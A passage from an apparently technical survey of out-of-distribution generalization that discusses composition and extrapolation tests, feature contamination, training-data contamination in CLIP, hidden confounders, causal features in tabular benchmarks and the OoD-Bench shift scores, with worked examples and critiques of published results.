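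The MPI3D composition test shows how hard it can be to recombine familiar values. In every training image, at least one of the arm's two rotation angles was among the lowest 6 of its 40 positions, while in the test images both angles were higher. The training set, 1 − 0.85² = 27.75% of all images, therefore included every position of each angle but not every combination. ResNet-50 scored about as low on the test images as it did on unseen values.

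The extrapolation test removed one of six object colours, one of three camera heights, one of three background colours, and 4 of 40 positions for each angle. This left 5/6 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 30% of the images. A dataset can therefore include most values of every factor and still miss most of the possible images.

To locate the errors, Schott and colleagues ran further tests in which only one factor had an unseen value. The models' estimates were usually closer to the training average than the true values were. For example, if sizes in training averaged 2.5, a model might estimate 3.9 for an object of size 6. Networks with different designs made similar errors. Some of the errors are hard to blame on the networks. In MPI3D, for instance, object colours are numbered from 0 to 5, and the networks could not have learned from the training images that the missing colour was number 5.

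The models predicted the other factors about as well as they did on the random split, though their scores varied much more. This result matters more for classification, where the label is usually familiar and some other factor takes the unseen value. It suggests that a model can often still predict one factor when another takes a new value. Camera height was an exception and had a large effect overall, because moving the camera also moves everything in the image.

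Pretraining did not reliably solve the problem. ResNet-50's extrapolation score on MPI3D rose from 22.0 to 54.1 with pretraining on a large version of ImageNet, but its composition score fell slightly, from 26.3 to 23.8. On a rendered version of the same scenes, its extrapolation score fell from 14.9 to 11.2, a difference well within the variation between runs.

An unseen combination can be harder for a model than an unseen value. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) studied CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions, using training sets with controlled mixtures of classes and domains (kinds of image, such as sketches). Models needed a variety of domains in training to do well on either new domains or new pairs of domain and class. In some settings, they did worse on a new pair than on a domain missing from training. One possible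 reason, as with the dim squares above, is that a model trained on sketches of only some classes can learn that a sketch never shows the others.

### Features that networks learn although they predict nothing

In the corner-contrast example, the classifier failed because dim light weakened the signal it relied on. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2024) describes a failure in which the signal stays as strong as before. A network learns a background feature uncorrelated with the label, then fails when the background changes.

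In their theoretical model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a sum of features with different strengths. Core features are multiplied by y, so their sign reveals the label. Background features are not multiplied by y, and their strengths are independent of it. In training, all strengths lie between 0 and 1. In the test data, the core features keep the same distribution, but the background strengths lie between −1 and 0, which never occurred in training.

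The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron in it computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if positive, or zero otherwise. Zhang and colleagues prove that, early in training, many neurons become active almost only for one class. When an example leaves a neuron inactive, it doesn't change the neuron's weights, which only undergo a small general shrinkage. A neuron's weight on a background feature therefore changes in proportion to the feature's average contribution from examples of the neuron's own class that activate it, minus the same quantity for the other class.

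Suppose the background strength averages 0.5, and a neuron is active for 99% of one class and 1% of the other, regardless of the background. The difference is 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.245, so the weight grows. In a linear network, every neuron responds to both classes, so the two parts cancel and the difference is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Zhang and colleagues prove that linear networks in this setting learn almost nothing about the background. By the same arithmetic, if background strengths in training were spread evenly around zero, their average would be about 0 and the weight would grow little.

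The weight that a neuron acquires on the background does no harm in training. If core features contribute 1 to the neuron's sum and the background contributes 0.6, the total is 1.6. Reversing the background lowers the total to 0.4. If the background contributed 1.2 instead, reversing it would lower the total to −0.2, so the neuron would output zero and lose the information from the core features. The main theorem shows that the loss becomes very small on in-distribution data but remains substantial on out-of-distribution data. This loss also penalises correct answers given with a small margin, so the theorem does not establish how far accuracy falls.

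Training gave the neurons a specific dependence on the background, and that dependence determines the direction of the change when the background shifts to unseen values. The usual account of unseen values, in which training leaves the model's behaviour undetermined, therefore doesn't fit this failure well. The background is not a spurious feature either, because it never predicted the label, so a developer who looked only for correlations with the label would find nothing wrong with the dataset.

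It is less clear how much this explains the failure of real networks. Zhang and colleagues trained new networks to reproduce the internal representations of six pretrained models, including versions of CLIP, on ID images. The new networks were about as accurate as the originals on ID data, but much less accurate on OOD data. On test sets based on ImageNet, the new networks closed only about half the gap in robustness between ordinary networks and the originals. The researchers argue that spurious features can't explain the remaining gap, because the originals' representations would contain the same ones.

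A simpler explanation is that the pretrained models had trained on images like the OOD ones and the new networks had not. Zhang and colleagues reject it, citing an earlier study in which CLIP remained robust after researchers removed images resembling the test sets from its training data. Later work by some of the same researchers showed that this removal was far from complete.

### What web-scale training data contained

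Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, distinguish sample contamination, where the training data contain copies or near-copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they contain other images of the same kind. If a test image is a sketch of a dog, for example, a training sketch of a different dog is domain contamination. Removing near-copies fixes only sample contamination, and a factor value is unseen only if the training data are also free of domain contamination.

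One study measured how common renditions, meaning sketches, paintings, clip art and similar images, are in a collection of about 200 million captioned images from the web. Researchers labelled 19,000 of the collection's images by hand, then trained classifiers to separate renditions from natural images. At a strict threshold, at least 7.9% of the collection, or 16 million images, were renditions, and a looser threshold gave 13.9%. The training set from the earlier removal study still contained at least 6.4% renditions. Even ImageNet, which many studies treat as purely photographic, contained at least 0.4%.

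They then trained CLIP models from scratch on 57 million images each and tested them on sets from which they had removed images of the wrong kind. A model trained only on natural images was 17.8% accurate on renditions, while one trained on a random sample of the collection was 39.6% accurate. The random sample also had more images that were hard to classify as either kind, so they made a cleaner comparison with a third model, replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions. Accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 39.7% to 39.0%.

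The 17.8% accuracy is far above chance on test sets with hundreds of classes, so the model did transfer something from photographs to drawings. But most of CLIP's apparent ability to handle an unseen style came from training on that style. The ratio between the natural-only and random-sample models stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect it to hold for larger sets, which they did not test. Their result does not affect the theorem about feature contamination, but it means that differences in training data could explain some of the gap between the pretrained models and the networks that imitated them.

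Few researchers can do this kind of check on a commercial model, because they don't have its training data. *OODBench* (2026) argues that for models trained on open web data, nobody can verify that a test's supposedly unseen categories are in fact unseen. Statistical tests for leaked benchmarks address only whether a model trained on the benchmark itself. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether models favoured the order in which a benchmark's items were published, a possible sign that they had trained on the file. Two of 12 model-benchmark pairs gave a significant result. The study attributed one of these to the way the benchmark groups its items, because a comparison model showed the same preference and it vanished under a different ordering. Even a clean result would show only that the test did not detect training on those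 particular items. The model could still have trained on thousands of other images from the same scanner.

Another approach is to invent values that the web is unlikely to contain. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) first examined ImageNet-C, a standard test set of photographs with added blur, noise and similar effects, and easily found images with the same effects in web-scale training data. They therefore designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, their new test set was about 70 from the web data, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

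Models also did worse on the new distortions, but that alone is weak evidence that unfamiliarity was the cause, because a heavy distortion can destroy the information needed to recognise the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large model on images with the same distortions. Its accuracy on photographs broken into vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6%, so most of the information was still there and the main problem had been lack of training on that distortion. On photographs with stickers, accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, compared with over 99% on undistorted images. The remaining errors may occur because the stickers hide the object, which no change to the training set could fix.

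Unfamiliar distortions did not always reduce accuracy much. Before any fine-tuning, the same model was 88.2% accurate on images overlaid with a checkerboard of light and dark squares. Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models clearly beat the best person on checkerboards, stickers and overlaid geometric shapes, and did about as well on the other three distortions.

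## Variables missing from the input that change the right answer

No photograph shows the standing order in Explanation 3, whereas an ordinary photograph would show the part of an object that a sticker hides. The order is an unmeasured variable, U. As before, X is the input and Y is the label. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that affects both X and Y. The order isn't a confounder because it changes the right bin (Y) but not the photograph (X). It would be one if it also told the workers to dim the lamps, because that would change the photograph.

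For an input x, the probability of each label depends on U as follows, where the sum runs over all values u that U can take:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, U = u) × P(U = u | X = x)

The first factor is the rule that holds once we know U, and the second is how common each value of U is among cases with that input. If the distribution of U changes, the second factor usually changes, and so does P(Y | X), even though the rule stays the same. At the sorting line, for example, an order that reverses 18.75% of the labels lowers the share of round objects that belong in the circle bin from 100% to 81.25%.

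A change in an unmeasured variable U doesn't always alter P(Y | X). Reddy and colleagues compare three cases. If U affects only the input X, and X affects the label Y, a change in U causes covariate shift, which leaves P(Y | X) unchanged. If U affects only Y, and Y affects X (as a disease produces symptoms), the change causes label shift. If U affects both, P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together.

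P(Y | X) can also change without any confounding. Let Y = X + U, with U independent of X. In training, U is 0 or 1 equally often, so the best prediction from X alone is X + 0.5, which is always off by 0.5. In the test data, U is always 2, so Y = X + 2 and the prediction is always 1.5 too low. More training data from the same source would not help, because X + 0.5 is already the best prediction for that source.

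If the data also include a column W that always equals U, a linear model fitted to X and W learns Y = X + W and makes no error on the test data, even though W was never 2 in training. W is a perfect proxy for U. A proxy is a measured variable that carries information about an unmeasured one. The result also depends on the form of the model. A decision tree that had learned only to separate W = 0 from W = 1 would treat W = 2 like W = 1, predict X + 1, and be wrong by 1.

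### A slope with the wrong sign

Reddy and colleagues demonstrate the effect of a hidden confounder, U, using synthetic data in which the average of U differs between environments. Y rises with X within each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data has a negative slope, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Three methods designed for OOD data gave similar results: IRM, V-REx (which penalises differences in error between environments) and Group DRO (which minimises the error of the worst group).

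The equations from another of their synthetic experiments show how this can happen. X is 0.3U plus noise, and Y is X − 2U plus noise. The average of U is −2 in the first of the two training environments and 2 in the second, so the average of X rises from −0.6 to 0.6 while the average of Y falls from 3.4 to −3.4. If U and the noise in X both have a variance of 1 within each environment (assumed here for the arithmetic), the slope of Y on X is 0.45 within each environment and −1.07 in the pooled data. The causal effect of X on Y, with U held fixed, is 1.

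A model that uses the causal effect does not always predict better in the test environments of that experiment, where the average of U is 0 or 4. The table gives mean squared errors calculated under the same assumptions, leaving out the noise in Y, which no model could predict.

| Prediction based on | Slope on X | Error when U averages 0 | Error when U averages 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, fitted to pooled data | −1.07 | 6.2 | 36.6 |
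| X, using its causal effect | 1 | 4.0 | 68.0 |
| X and the environment's average X | 0.45 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| X and U | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When U averages 4, the pooled regression slope predicts Y much better than the causal slope, even though it has the wrong sign. High X tends to occur with high U, which lowers Y, and the pooled slope partly reflects this. It is a bad guide to the effect of changing X, but it may still be the better choice for a model that only has to predict Y.

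The third row is a simple version of an approach that Reddy and colleagues tried. They gave the regression summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its mean and quantiles, and it recovered the upward trend. This requires a batch of inputs from the new environment, though not their labels, and the statistics must change because of U. If the average of X rose because someone had recalibrated an instrument, the model would wrongly attribute the rise to a change in U. In the earlier example, U does not affect X, so no statistic of X could be used to detect that U had become 2.

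### Splitting up predictive information

Reddy and colleagues argue more generally that models need to learn relationships specific to each environment. They measure success by mutual information. I(A; B) is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, usually counted in bits, and I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let E be the environment, F the features that a model extracts from its input, and Ŷ its prediction. They show that

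I(Y; Ŷ) = I(F; Y | E) − ½ I(F; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(F; E) − ½ I(Y; E | F) − I(F; Y | Ŷ)

The first term measures the information the features contain about the label within an environment. The last measures the information in the features that the prediction does not use. The four in the middle measure differences between environments, including label shift, I(Y; E), and concept shift, I(Y; E | F). The equation comes from expanding I(F; Y) in two ways and averaging the results. It holds whatever caused the differences, so it is not itself evidence of hidden confounding.

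Their next result does assume a hidden confounder, and effects that run in only one direction between X and Y. They argue that the four middle terms then cancel, so a model should maximise the information within environments and waste as little of it as possible. Their proof for the case in which X affects Y relies on two inequalities: I(F; E | Y) is at least I(F; E), and I(Y; E) is at least I(Y; E | F). But I(F; E) − I(F; E | Y) always equals I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | F). The first inequality requires this difference to be at most zero and the second requires it to be at least zero, so both can hold only when it is zero.

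The difference is often not zero. Suppose U differs so much between two equally common environments that nearly every input and label is 1 in one of them and 0 in the other. In the pooled data, the input predicts the label almost perfectly and provides nearly 1 bit of information about it. Within either environment, the label hardly varies, so the input can provide almost no information about it, and the simplified formula would put the predictive information near zero. Hidden confounding does not guarantee that the middle terms cancel, but they nearly did in many of the researchers' experiments on real data, so the formula may be a fair approximation there.

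### Eight tabular datasets

To show that hidden confounding is common in practice, Reddy and colleagues measured four kinds of shift in eight datasets from TableShift, a collection of tabular tasks. They estimated each shift on ten random subsets and found that every average differed significantly from zero, but an estimator that was always slightly too high would give the same result even if there were no shift.

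The concept shift values in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* can't be right. Every task has two possible labels, so no variable can provide more than 1 bit of information about a label, yet seven of the eight reported values are close to 2. The appendix names the software used, a toolbox for nonparametric entropy estimation, but not the units. Different units would not explain the values, since the limit is only 0.69 with natural logarithms. The three other measures imply much smaller values, because concept shift must equal label shift plus the shift in P(X | Y) minus the shift in P(X).

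| Dataset | Environments | Reported concept shift | Value implied by the other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | Admission sources | 2.03 | 0.08 |
| Food stamps | US regions | 2.12 | 0.05 |
| Income | US regions | 2.06 | 0.10 |
| Public health coverage | Disability statuses | 1.95 | 0.42 |
| Unemployment | Levels of education | 2.01 | 0.02 |
| Diabetes | Race categories | 2.13 | 0.06 |
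| Hypertension | Body mass index | 1.88 | 0.24 |
| ASSISTments (answers to school exercises) | Schools | 0.37 | 0.25 |

The implied values are rough because they depend on estimates from the same software. They still suggest that concept shift occurs in some of these datasets, but is far smaller than reported and varies widely between them.

P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all shift together without hidden confounding. In an invented example, X is whether a household is poor, which the data record, and Y is whether it receives food stamps. Suppose 80% of poor households and 20% of other households receive food stamps in two states. If 20% of households are poor in the first state and 60% in the second, the share receiving food stamps rises from 32% to 56%, and the share of recipients who are poor rises from 50% to 86%. The difference in poverty alone therefore shifts P(X), P(Y) and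 P(X | Y). If the second state also tightens its rules so that only 70% of its poor households receive food stamps, P(Y | X) shifts as well. The rules are an unmeasured variable, but they are not a confounder unless they also affect who is poor.

Letting U stand for anything that differs between environments would avoid this objection, but hidden confounding would then fit every possible dataset, and finding shifts would no longer count as evidence for it. A claim of hidden confounding therefore needs separate evidence about what U is.

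Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name possible hidden confounders for each dataset. Its suggestions are often plausible, such as state assistance policies that affect both household income and the use of food stamps. But they didn't ask whether there were any confounders, so the answers can show only that confounding is conceivable. For the unemployment dataset, GPT-4o listed "health and disability status", although disability status is already a column in the data.

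### Why more features can beat causal ones

Hidden confounding might also explain a puzzle about causal features. In theory, a model that uses only the causes of the label has the lowest worst-case error in new environments, however much the features change. This guarantee requires the input to include every direct cause, and the new environment to change only the features, not the process that produces the label from them.

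In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied this question using 16 tabular tasks covering health, employment, education, benefits and voting. They called a feature "causal" if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects it. A wider "arguably causal" group also included features whose effect on the label is plausible but uncertain, and features that both affect the label and are affected by it. For predicting diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal, obesity as arguably causal, and hypertension as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects it.

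In a study that trained about 42,000 models, using all features gave the best accuracy on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error. The arguably causal features also did better than the causal ones. Using only causal features did not reduce the drop in accuracy between environments, and in seven tasks the drop was significantly larger than with all features. Adding anti-causal features to causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them.

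These comparisons partly reflect how much information each model has. Nastl and Hardt classed only five of the 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, models using causal features did little more than predict the most common label. The accuracy of a model that always predicts that label equals the label's share of cases. If the share falls from 80% to 70% in a new environment, accuracy falls by 10 percentage points, even if the causes affect the label exactly as before. A large drop in accuracy for models using causal features is therefore weak evidence that a causal relation has changed.

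Reddy and colleagues repeated the comparison on TableShift datasets with two ordinary methods, XGBoost (which combines many decision trees) and a standard neural network, and three methods designed for OOD data. These are the average OOD accuracies:

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Standard neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
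| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

XGBoost gains 7.1 points from the additional features, but 6.8 of those points come from the arguably causal ones, many of which may really be causes. The remaining features add only 0.3 points for XGBoost and slightly lower the accuracy of three other methods. These averages clearly show that a short list of undisputed causes is not enough, but they give little support for adding features with no causal role.

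On the hidden-confounding account, the causal columns leave out U, and other columns help because they carry information about it. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) provides some support. It examined five tabular datasets, known as WhyShift, with 86,000 model configurations and found that changes in P(Y | X) were the main problem in about 80% of 169 pairs of training and target data. Missing variables are one possible cause, but new rules or a new way of recording the label can also change P(Y | X). Five datasets are also a small sample of the tables in use.

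Nastl and Hardt instead suggest that the best classifier for one environment stays the best in another if the second only reweights the cases in the first. This is true when the weights depend only on the inputs. Weights that also depend on the label can change P(Y | X), and therefore the best classifier, so this explanation fits covariate shift much better than the shifts that Liu and colleagues found to be most common.

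The features may also be misclassified. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, point out that several features Nastl and Hardt called causal have an unstable relation to the label, including place of birth and race in the income task, while many non-causal features are stable. They take this as a sign of either misclassified features or unmeasured confounders. Misclassification seems unlikely for place of birth, since income can't change where someone was born. In theory, stability is also guaranteed only when a model has all the causes, because the relation between income and one cause alone can change when another cause changes.

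A real cause can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt cite research in which smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but much less in California. Class size is correctly identified as a cause here, but the theory still fails because some other condition, perhaps an unmeasured one, determines how large its effect is.

Nastl and Hardt checked for misclassification by removing causal features one at a time, adding single features to the arguably causal set, and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost none significantly beat the full set. The exceptions were in ASSISTments, where models did better without the column for the skill being tested, although that skill clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. Five hundred subsets are a tiny fraction of the 33 million possible with 25 features, so the checks can't rule out a better combination.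 But if one column greatly hurt performance, some random subsets would probably have left it out and done better, as they did in ASSISTments.

Perhaps, then, the test environments were too similar to the training ones for non-causal features to do much harm. Machlanski and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data in which y is a times x, plus s times a weighted sum of other features, plus noise. They call x the causal feature and the others non-causal, though the equation uses all of them to produce y. In training, s is 1. A model with all features does better than one with x alone when s is also 1 in the test data, but worse when s is −1.

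If the other features are independent of x and average zero, the ranking reverses at s = 1/2. The model with all features includes their full weighted sum in its prediction, so its error from this source is proportional to 1 − s. The model with x alone leaves that sum out, so its error is proportional to s. Using all features is therefore better as long as the other features keep more than half their effect in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt found something similar in their own synthetic experiments, where causal features gave the best OOD accuracy only after a strong shift.

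These explanations are compatible. Mild shifts are enough to explain why extra features help, since extra information usually improves predictions. Hidden confounding is a stronger claim, and measuring the suspected variable and checking whether P(Y | X) becomes more stable when the model includes it would be a better test. Cai and colleagues did something similar when they restored education to the West Virginia data and recovered the accuracy lost in Maryland.

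### What a proxy can repair

Developers often cannot obtain the missing variable and have to rely on proxies, which are usually imperfect. In the earlier example, Y = X + U, if the proxy is U plus random noise with the same variance that U has in training, the best linear model gives the proxy a weight of only 0.5. When U becomes 2, the model's average error is 0.75, half of what it was without the proxy. With 20 such proxies whose noise is independent, the noise mostly averages out and the error falls to about 0.07. In Reddy and colleagues' synthetic data, errors likewise fell as they raised the number of proxies from 0 to 20 or made a single proxy less noisy.

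All this assumes that the proxy keeps the same relation to U. Suppose W equals U in training, but the new environment doesn't collect it and the software fills in 0. The model now predicts X + 0 when the right answer is X + 2. The proxy has become a spurious feature, and the model's error of 2 is larger than the 1.5 it would have had with no proxy. A proxy whose meaning changes between environments can therefore increase concept shift, so Reddy and colleagues' argument that adding informative variables reduces it can't hold for every such variable.

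Some methods need further assumptions. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a mixture of experts, each for a particular value of the hidden confounder. It requires proxies that take a limited set of values, and every confounder value in the test data must also have occurred in training. The jump to U = 2 would break the second condition. In Reddy and colleagues' own experiments, proxies helped even when the values of U in training and test data overlapped little or not at all, but the researchers had generated those proxies from U by a rule that stayed the same in every environment.

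Unlabelled data from the new environment can sometimes make up for a gap in the training data when the relevant variable is recorded. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, consider training data that lack one combination of label and background, such as waterbirds on water. Their method estimates how common each combination is in the new data and uses this to adjust the predictions. It assumes that images with a given label and background look the same in the training data and the new data. The method could not detect the standing order at the sorting line, because photographs from a plant with the order look the same as those from a plant without it.

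Removing information about the environment can also be a mistake. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, study models that estimate age from molecular data and often do badly on new groups because of attributes such as race, gender or tissue. They train a network to predict age from features that contain as little information as possible about such attributes. This can help if the model would otherwise rely on an accidental link between tissue and age in the training sample. But if the same molecular reading indicates different ages in different tissues, the model needs information about the tissue. Likewise, in Reddy and colleagues' equation, reducing I(F; E), the information that features carry about the environment, can also reduce the information that predictions carry about the label.

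## Measuring which kind of shift separates two datasets

Removing information about the environment helps with some shifts and does harm with others, so a developer needs to know how the training and test data differ. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, propose two scores that can be estimated from any two labelled datasets. Diversity shift measures how much of the data has feature values that occur in only one dataset. Correlation shift measures how much the relation between label and feature changes, over values that occur in both. (OODBench, the 2026 work mentioned earlier, is separate.)

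The definitions separate causal features, such as the shape of a digit, which determine the label, from non-causal features, such as its colour, which affect the image but not the label. Ye and colleagues assume that every value of the causal features occurs in both datasets and has the same relation to the label in both. They also assume that each label is equally common in the two datasets, which reweighting can arrange. Any remaining difference between the datasets must then involve the non-causal features.

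Let z be a value of the non-causal features, with probability p(z) in the training data and q(z) in the test data. Let p(y | z) and q(y | z) be the probabilities of label y given that value. S is the set of values that occur in only one dataset, and T is the set of values that occur in both. Then

Diversity shift = ½ Σ |p(z) − q(z)|, summed over z in S

Correlation shift = ½ Σ √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ |p(y | z) − q(y | z)|, where the outer sum runs over z in T and the inner sum over all labels y

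For continuous features, integrals over z replace the sums. The square root gives little weight to values that are rare in either dataset. Both scores lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose half the training images are red and half blue, while the test set is 30% red, 30% blue and 40% green. In training, red images have label 1 with probability 0.9 and blue images with probability 0.1. In the test set, images of every colour have label 1 with probability 0.5. Only green is in S, so diversity shift is ½ × 0.4 = 0.2. Red and blue each have weight √(0.5 × 0.3) = √0.15, and for each colour the probabilities of the two labels both change by 0.4, a total of 0.8. Correlation shift is therefore ½ × 2 × √0.15 × 0.8, or about 0.31.

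Diversity shift is 0.2 because the formula averages the share of images in each dataset whose colour is missing from the other, which is 40% for the test set and 0% for the training set. Swapping the datasets would leave both scores the same, even though a model trained on all three colours would meet no new colour at test time. Adding green images also lowers correlation shift, even though red and blue are just as misleading as before. With a test set that was half red and half blue, correlation shift would be 0.4.

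Neither score changes when values already seen in training only become more common. If 5% of training photographs and 50% of test photographs are dim, and lighting is unrelated to the label in both sets, both scores are zero. Wiles and colleagues call this low-data drift, and it can still lower accuracy.

### Estimating the scores from images

Nobody has a list of the non-causal features in a photograph, so Ye and colleagues train a network to find features that differ between the datasets. The network compresses an image into eight numbers, combines them with the image's label, and predicts which dataset the image and label came from.

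The label matters because a change in correlation may be undetectable without it. In the colour example, with equal numbers of images from each dataset, a red image with label 1 has a 75% chance of coming from the training set, while a red image with label 0 has a 75% chance of coming from the test set. Green images always come from the test set. A network that learned all this would identify the correct dataset 80% of the time, the best possible score.

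Next, Ye and colleagues estimate how densely each dataset fills the space of the eight numbers by placing a small bell curve on every data point and adding the curves. They assign a point to S if either density is below 10⁻¹² there, and to T if both are above 0.0005. The remaining points add to neither score. They approximate the integrals by sampling 10,000 points from a density fitted to the pooled data. For correlation shift, they also fit a separate density for each label and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of the label at each point.

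They tested the method on coloured digits, where the right answer is known. If their settings give the probability that colour matches the label, the formula implies correlation shifts of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 in four of the tests. The estimates were 0.67, 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, somewhat low but in the right order. When they coloured the test digits blue, which hardly occurred in training, the estimated diversity shift was 0.93. Maximum mean discrepancy, a standard distance between distributions, was only about 0.01 even for the largest change in correlation.

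The estimates are much less stable than this suggests. On Colored MNIST, one kind of network gave correlation shift estimates between 0.16 and 0.77 after 500 epochs of training, and between 0.82 and 0.98 after 4,000. On PACS, a dataset of photographs and drawings, one estimate of diversity shift was 2.68, although diversity shift cannot exceed 1. Estimates can exceed this limit because the method fits the density of the pooled data and the density of each dataset independently, so the fitted densities may be inconsistent.

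Ye and colleagues report that the choice of network made no significant difference on Colored MNIST, but their test seems mistaken. The estimated correlation shift averaged 0.79 with the smallest network and 0.64 with the largest, and the five estimates for each network varied little. Pooling these estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all near zero, gives the reported p-value of 0.66. Comparing the correlation estimates alone gives a p-value below 0.01.

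### Where the benchmarks fall

| Dataset | Main difference between environments | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, photographs | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | Locations of wildlife cameras | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospitals | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | Styles of image | 0.43 | 0.08 |
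| Colored MNIST | Link between colour and label | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| NICO | Link between setting and label | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA (modified) | Link between gender and hair colour | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a model got them wrong | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| ImageNetV2 | A replication of the ImageNet test set | 0.01 | 0.49 |

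The first four datasets and the three from Colored MNIST to CelebA form two clear groups, largely as one would expect from how they were built. In NICO, for example, most training animals are in forests or on grass, while most training vehicles are on snow or beaches. The test set reverses this. In the modified CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, about 6% of the blond people in training are men, compared with half in the test set.

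The exact numbers are less reliable. Camelyon17's score is outside the possible range, and its standard error is 0.80. Counting the settings in NICO's training and test sets gives a correlation shift of 0.86, far above the estimated 0.24. Part of the gap may be because the network had to distinguish all the environments, including two training environments that are nearly alike. The network may also have failed to learn a feature as complex as "on snow" from a few thousand photographs, and features it doesn't learn can't contribute to the score.

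ImageNet-R's low diversity shift is also odd, because its renditions look very different from ImageNet's photographs, and PACS, which has a similar contrast, scores 0.81. ImageNetV2 has nearly as much correlation shift as Colored MNIST, although people can barely tell it from the original ImageNet. That score may be too high, because ImageNetV2 has only ten images per class, and noise in densities estimated from so few images tends to raise a score built from absolute differences. If the score is right, a change in spurious correlations could explain why models are less accurate on ImageNetV2.

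To support their explanation, Ye and colleagues compared ERM on ImageNetV2 with three methods that did at least as well as ERM on the diversity group. ERM scored 32.4%, and the others scored 31.9%, 31.0% and 28.3%. Ye and colleagues expected ERM to lead here, but its lead is weak evidence about the cause. The 0.5-point gap between ERM and the next-best method is within the error bars, and without accuracies on ImageNet itself, we can't rule out that the other methods are simply worse at ImageNet classification.

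### Which methods did best on each group

Earlier comparisons had found that methods designed for OOD data rarely beat ERM. Ye and colleagues suspected that averaging over both kinds of shift hid some real gains. They compared ERM with 15 other methods, using a small image network on every dataset except Colored MNIST. On each dataset, a method gained a point if its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and lost a point if below. The table gives total points, with average accuracy in brackets.

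| Method | Diversity group | Correlation group |
|---|---|---|
| RSC (suppresses the features a network uses most) | +2 (71.1%) | −1 (61.4%) |
| MMD (makes features similar across environments) | +2 (69.7%) | −1 (68.5%) |
| SagNet (reduces reliance on image style) | +1 (70.4%) | −2 (62.0%) |
| ERM | 0 (70.5%) | 0 (63.1%) |
| IRM | −1 (70.3%) | 0 (73.0%) |
| V-REx | −1 (70.0%) | +1 (71.7%) |
| Group DRO | −1 (68.9%) | +1 (63.7%) |

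No method scored above zero on both groups, and Ye and colleagues conclude that researchers should test new methods on both kinds of shift. That advice is sound, but the ranking is fragile because the scores ignore the size of each difference. MMD scored +2 on the diversity group by gaining at most half a percentage point on three datasets, while losing more than four percentage points on Terra Incognita. Its average accuracy was below ERM's on the diversity group and above ERM's on the correlation group, the reverse of what its scores suggest.

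The gains of V-REx and Group DRO on the correlation group come entirely from Colored MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, only RSC gained a point, and it did so on NICO. The researchers chose the settings for Colored MNIST and CelebA using validation data from the test distribution, which a developer facing an unknown environment would not have.

These rankings are now mainly of historical interest. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) describes a method, built on a pretrained vision-language model, that beat every method in OoD-Bench on both kinds of shift, by more than 20% on NICO and around 10% on PACS. Pretraining could explain much of this improvement, because Ye and colleagues trained their NICO models from scratch, and the later model's web-scale training data probably included the styles in PACS.

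*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) changes the type of model less radically and reports better results than ERM on five real image datasets, including PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. Its method looks for updates that suit all the training environments. The paper again used validation data from the test environment to choose settings, and the method did less well on the synthetic datasets.

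If no method is best for every shift, a developer might choose one based on the dataset's properties. Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, trained a small network to make this choice. They created 720 tasks from CelebA, varying the number of examples, how often the label matched a second attribute, and how unevenly the labels and attributes were distributed. On each task they trained models with five methods: ERM, Group DRO, oversampling rare groups, undersampling common ones, and adjusting the model's outputs to give rare groups a larger margin. They trained the network on 80% of the tasks to predict which methods would come within five percentage points of the best.

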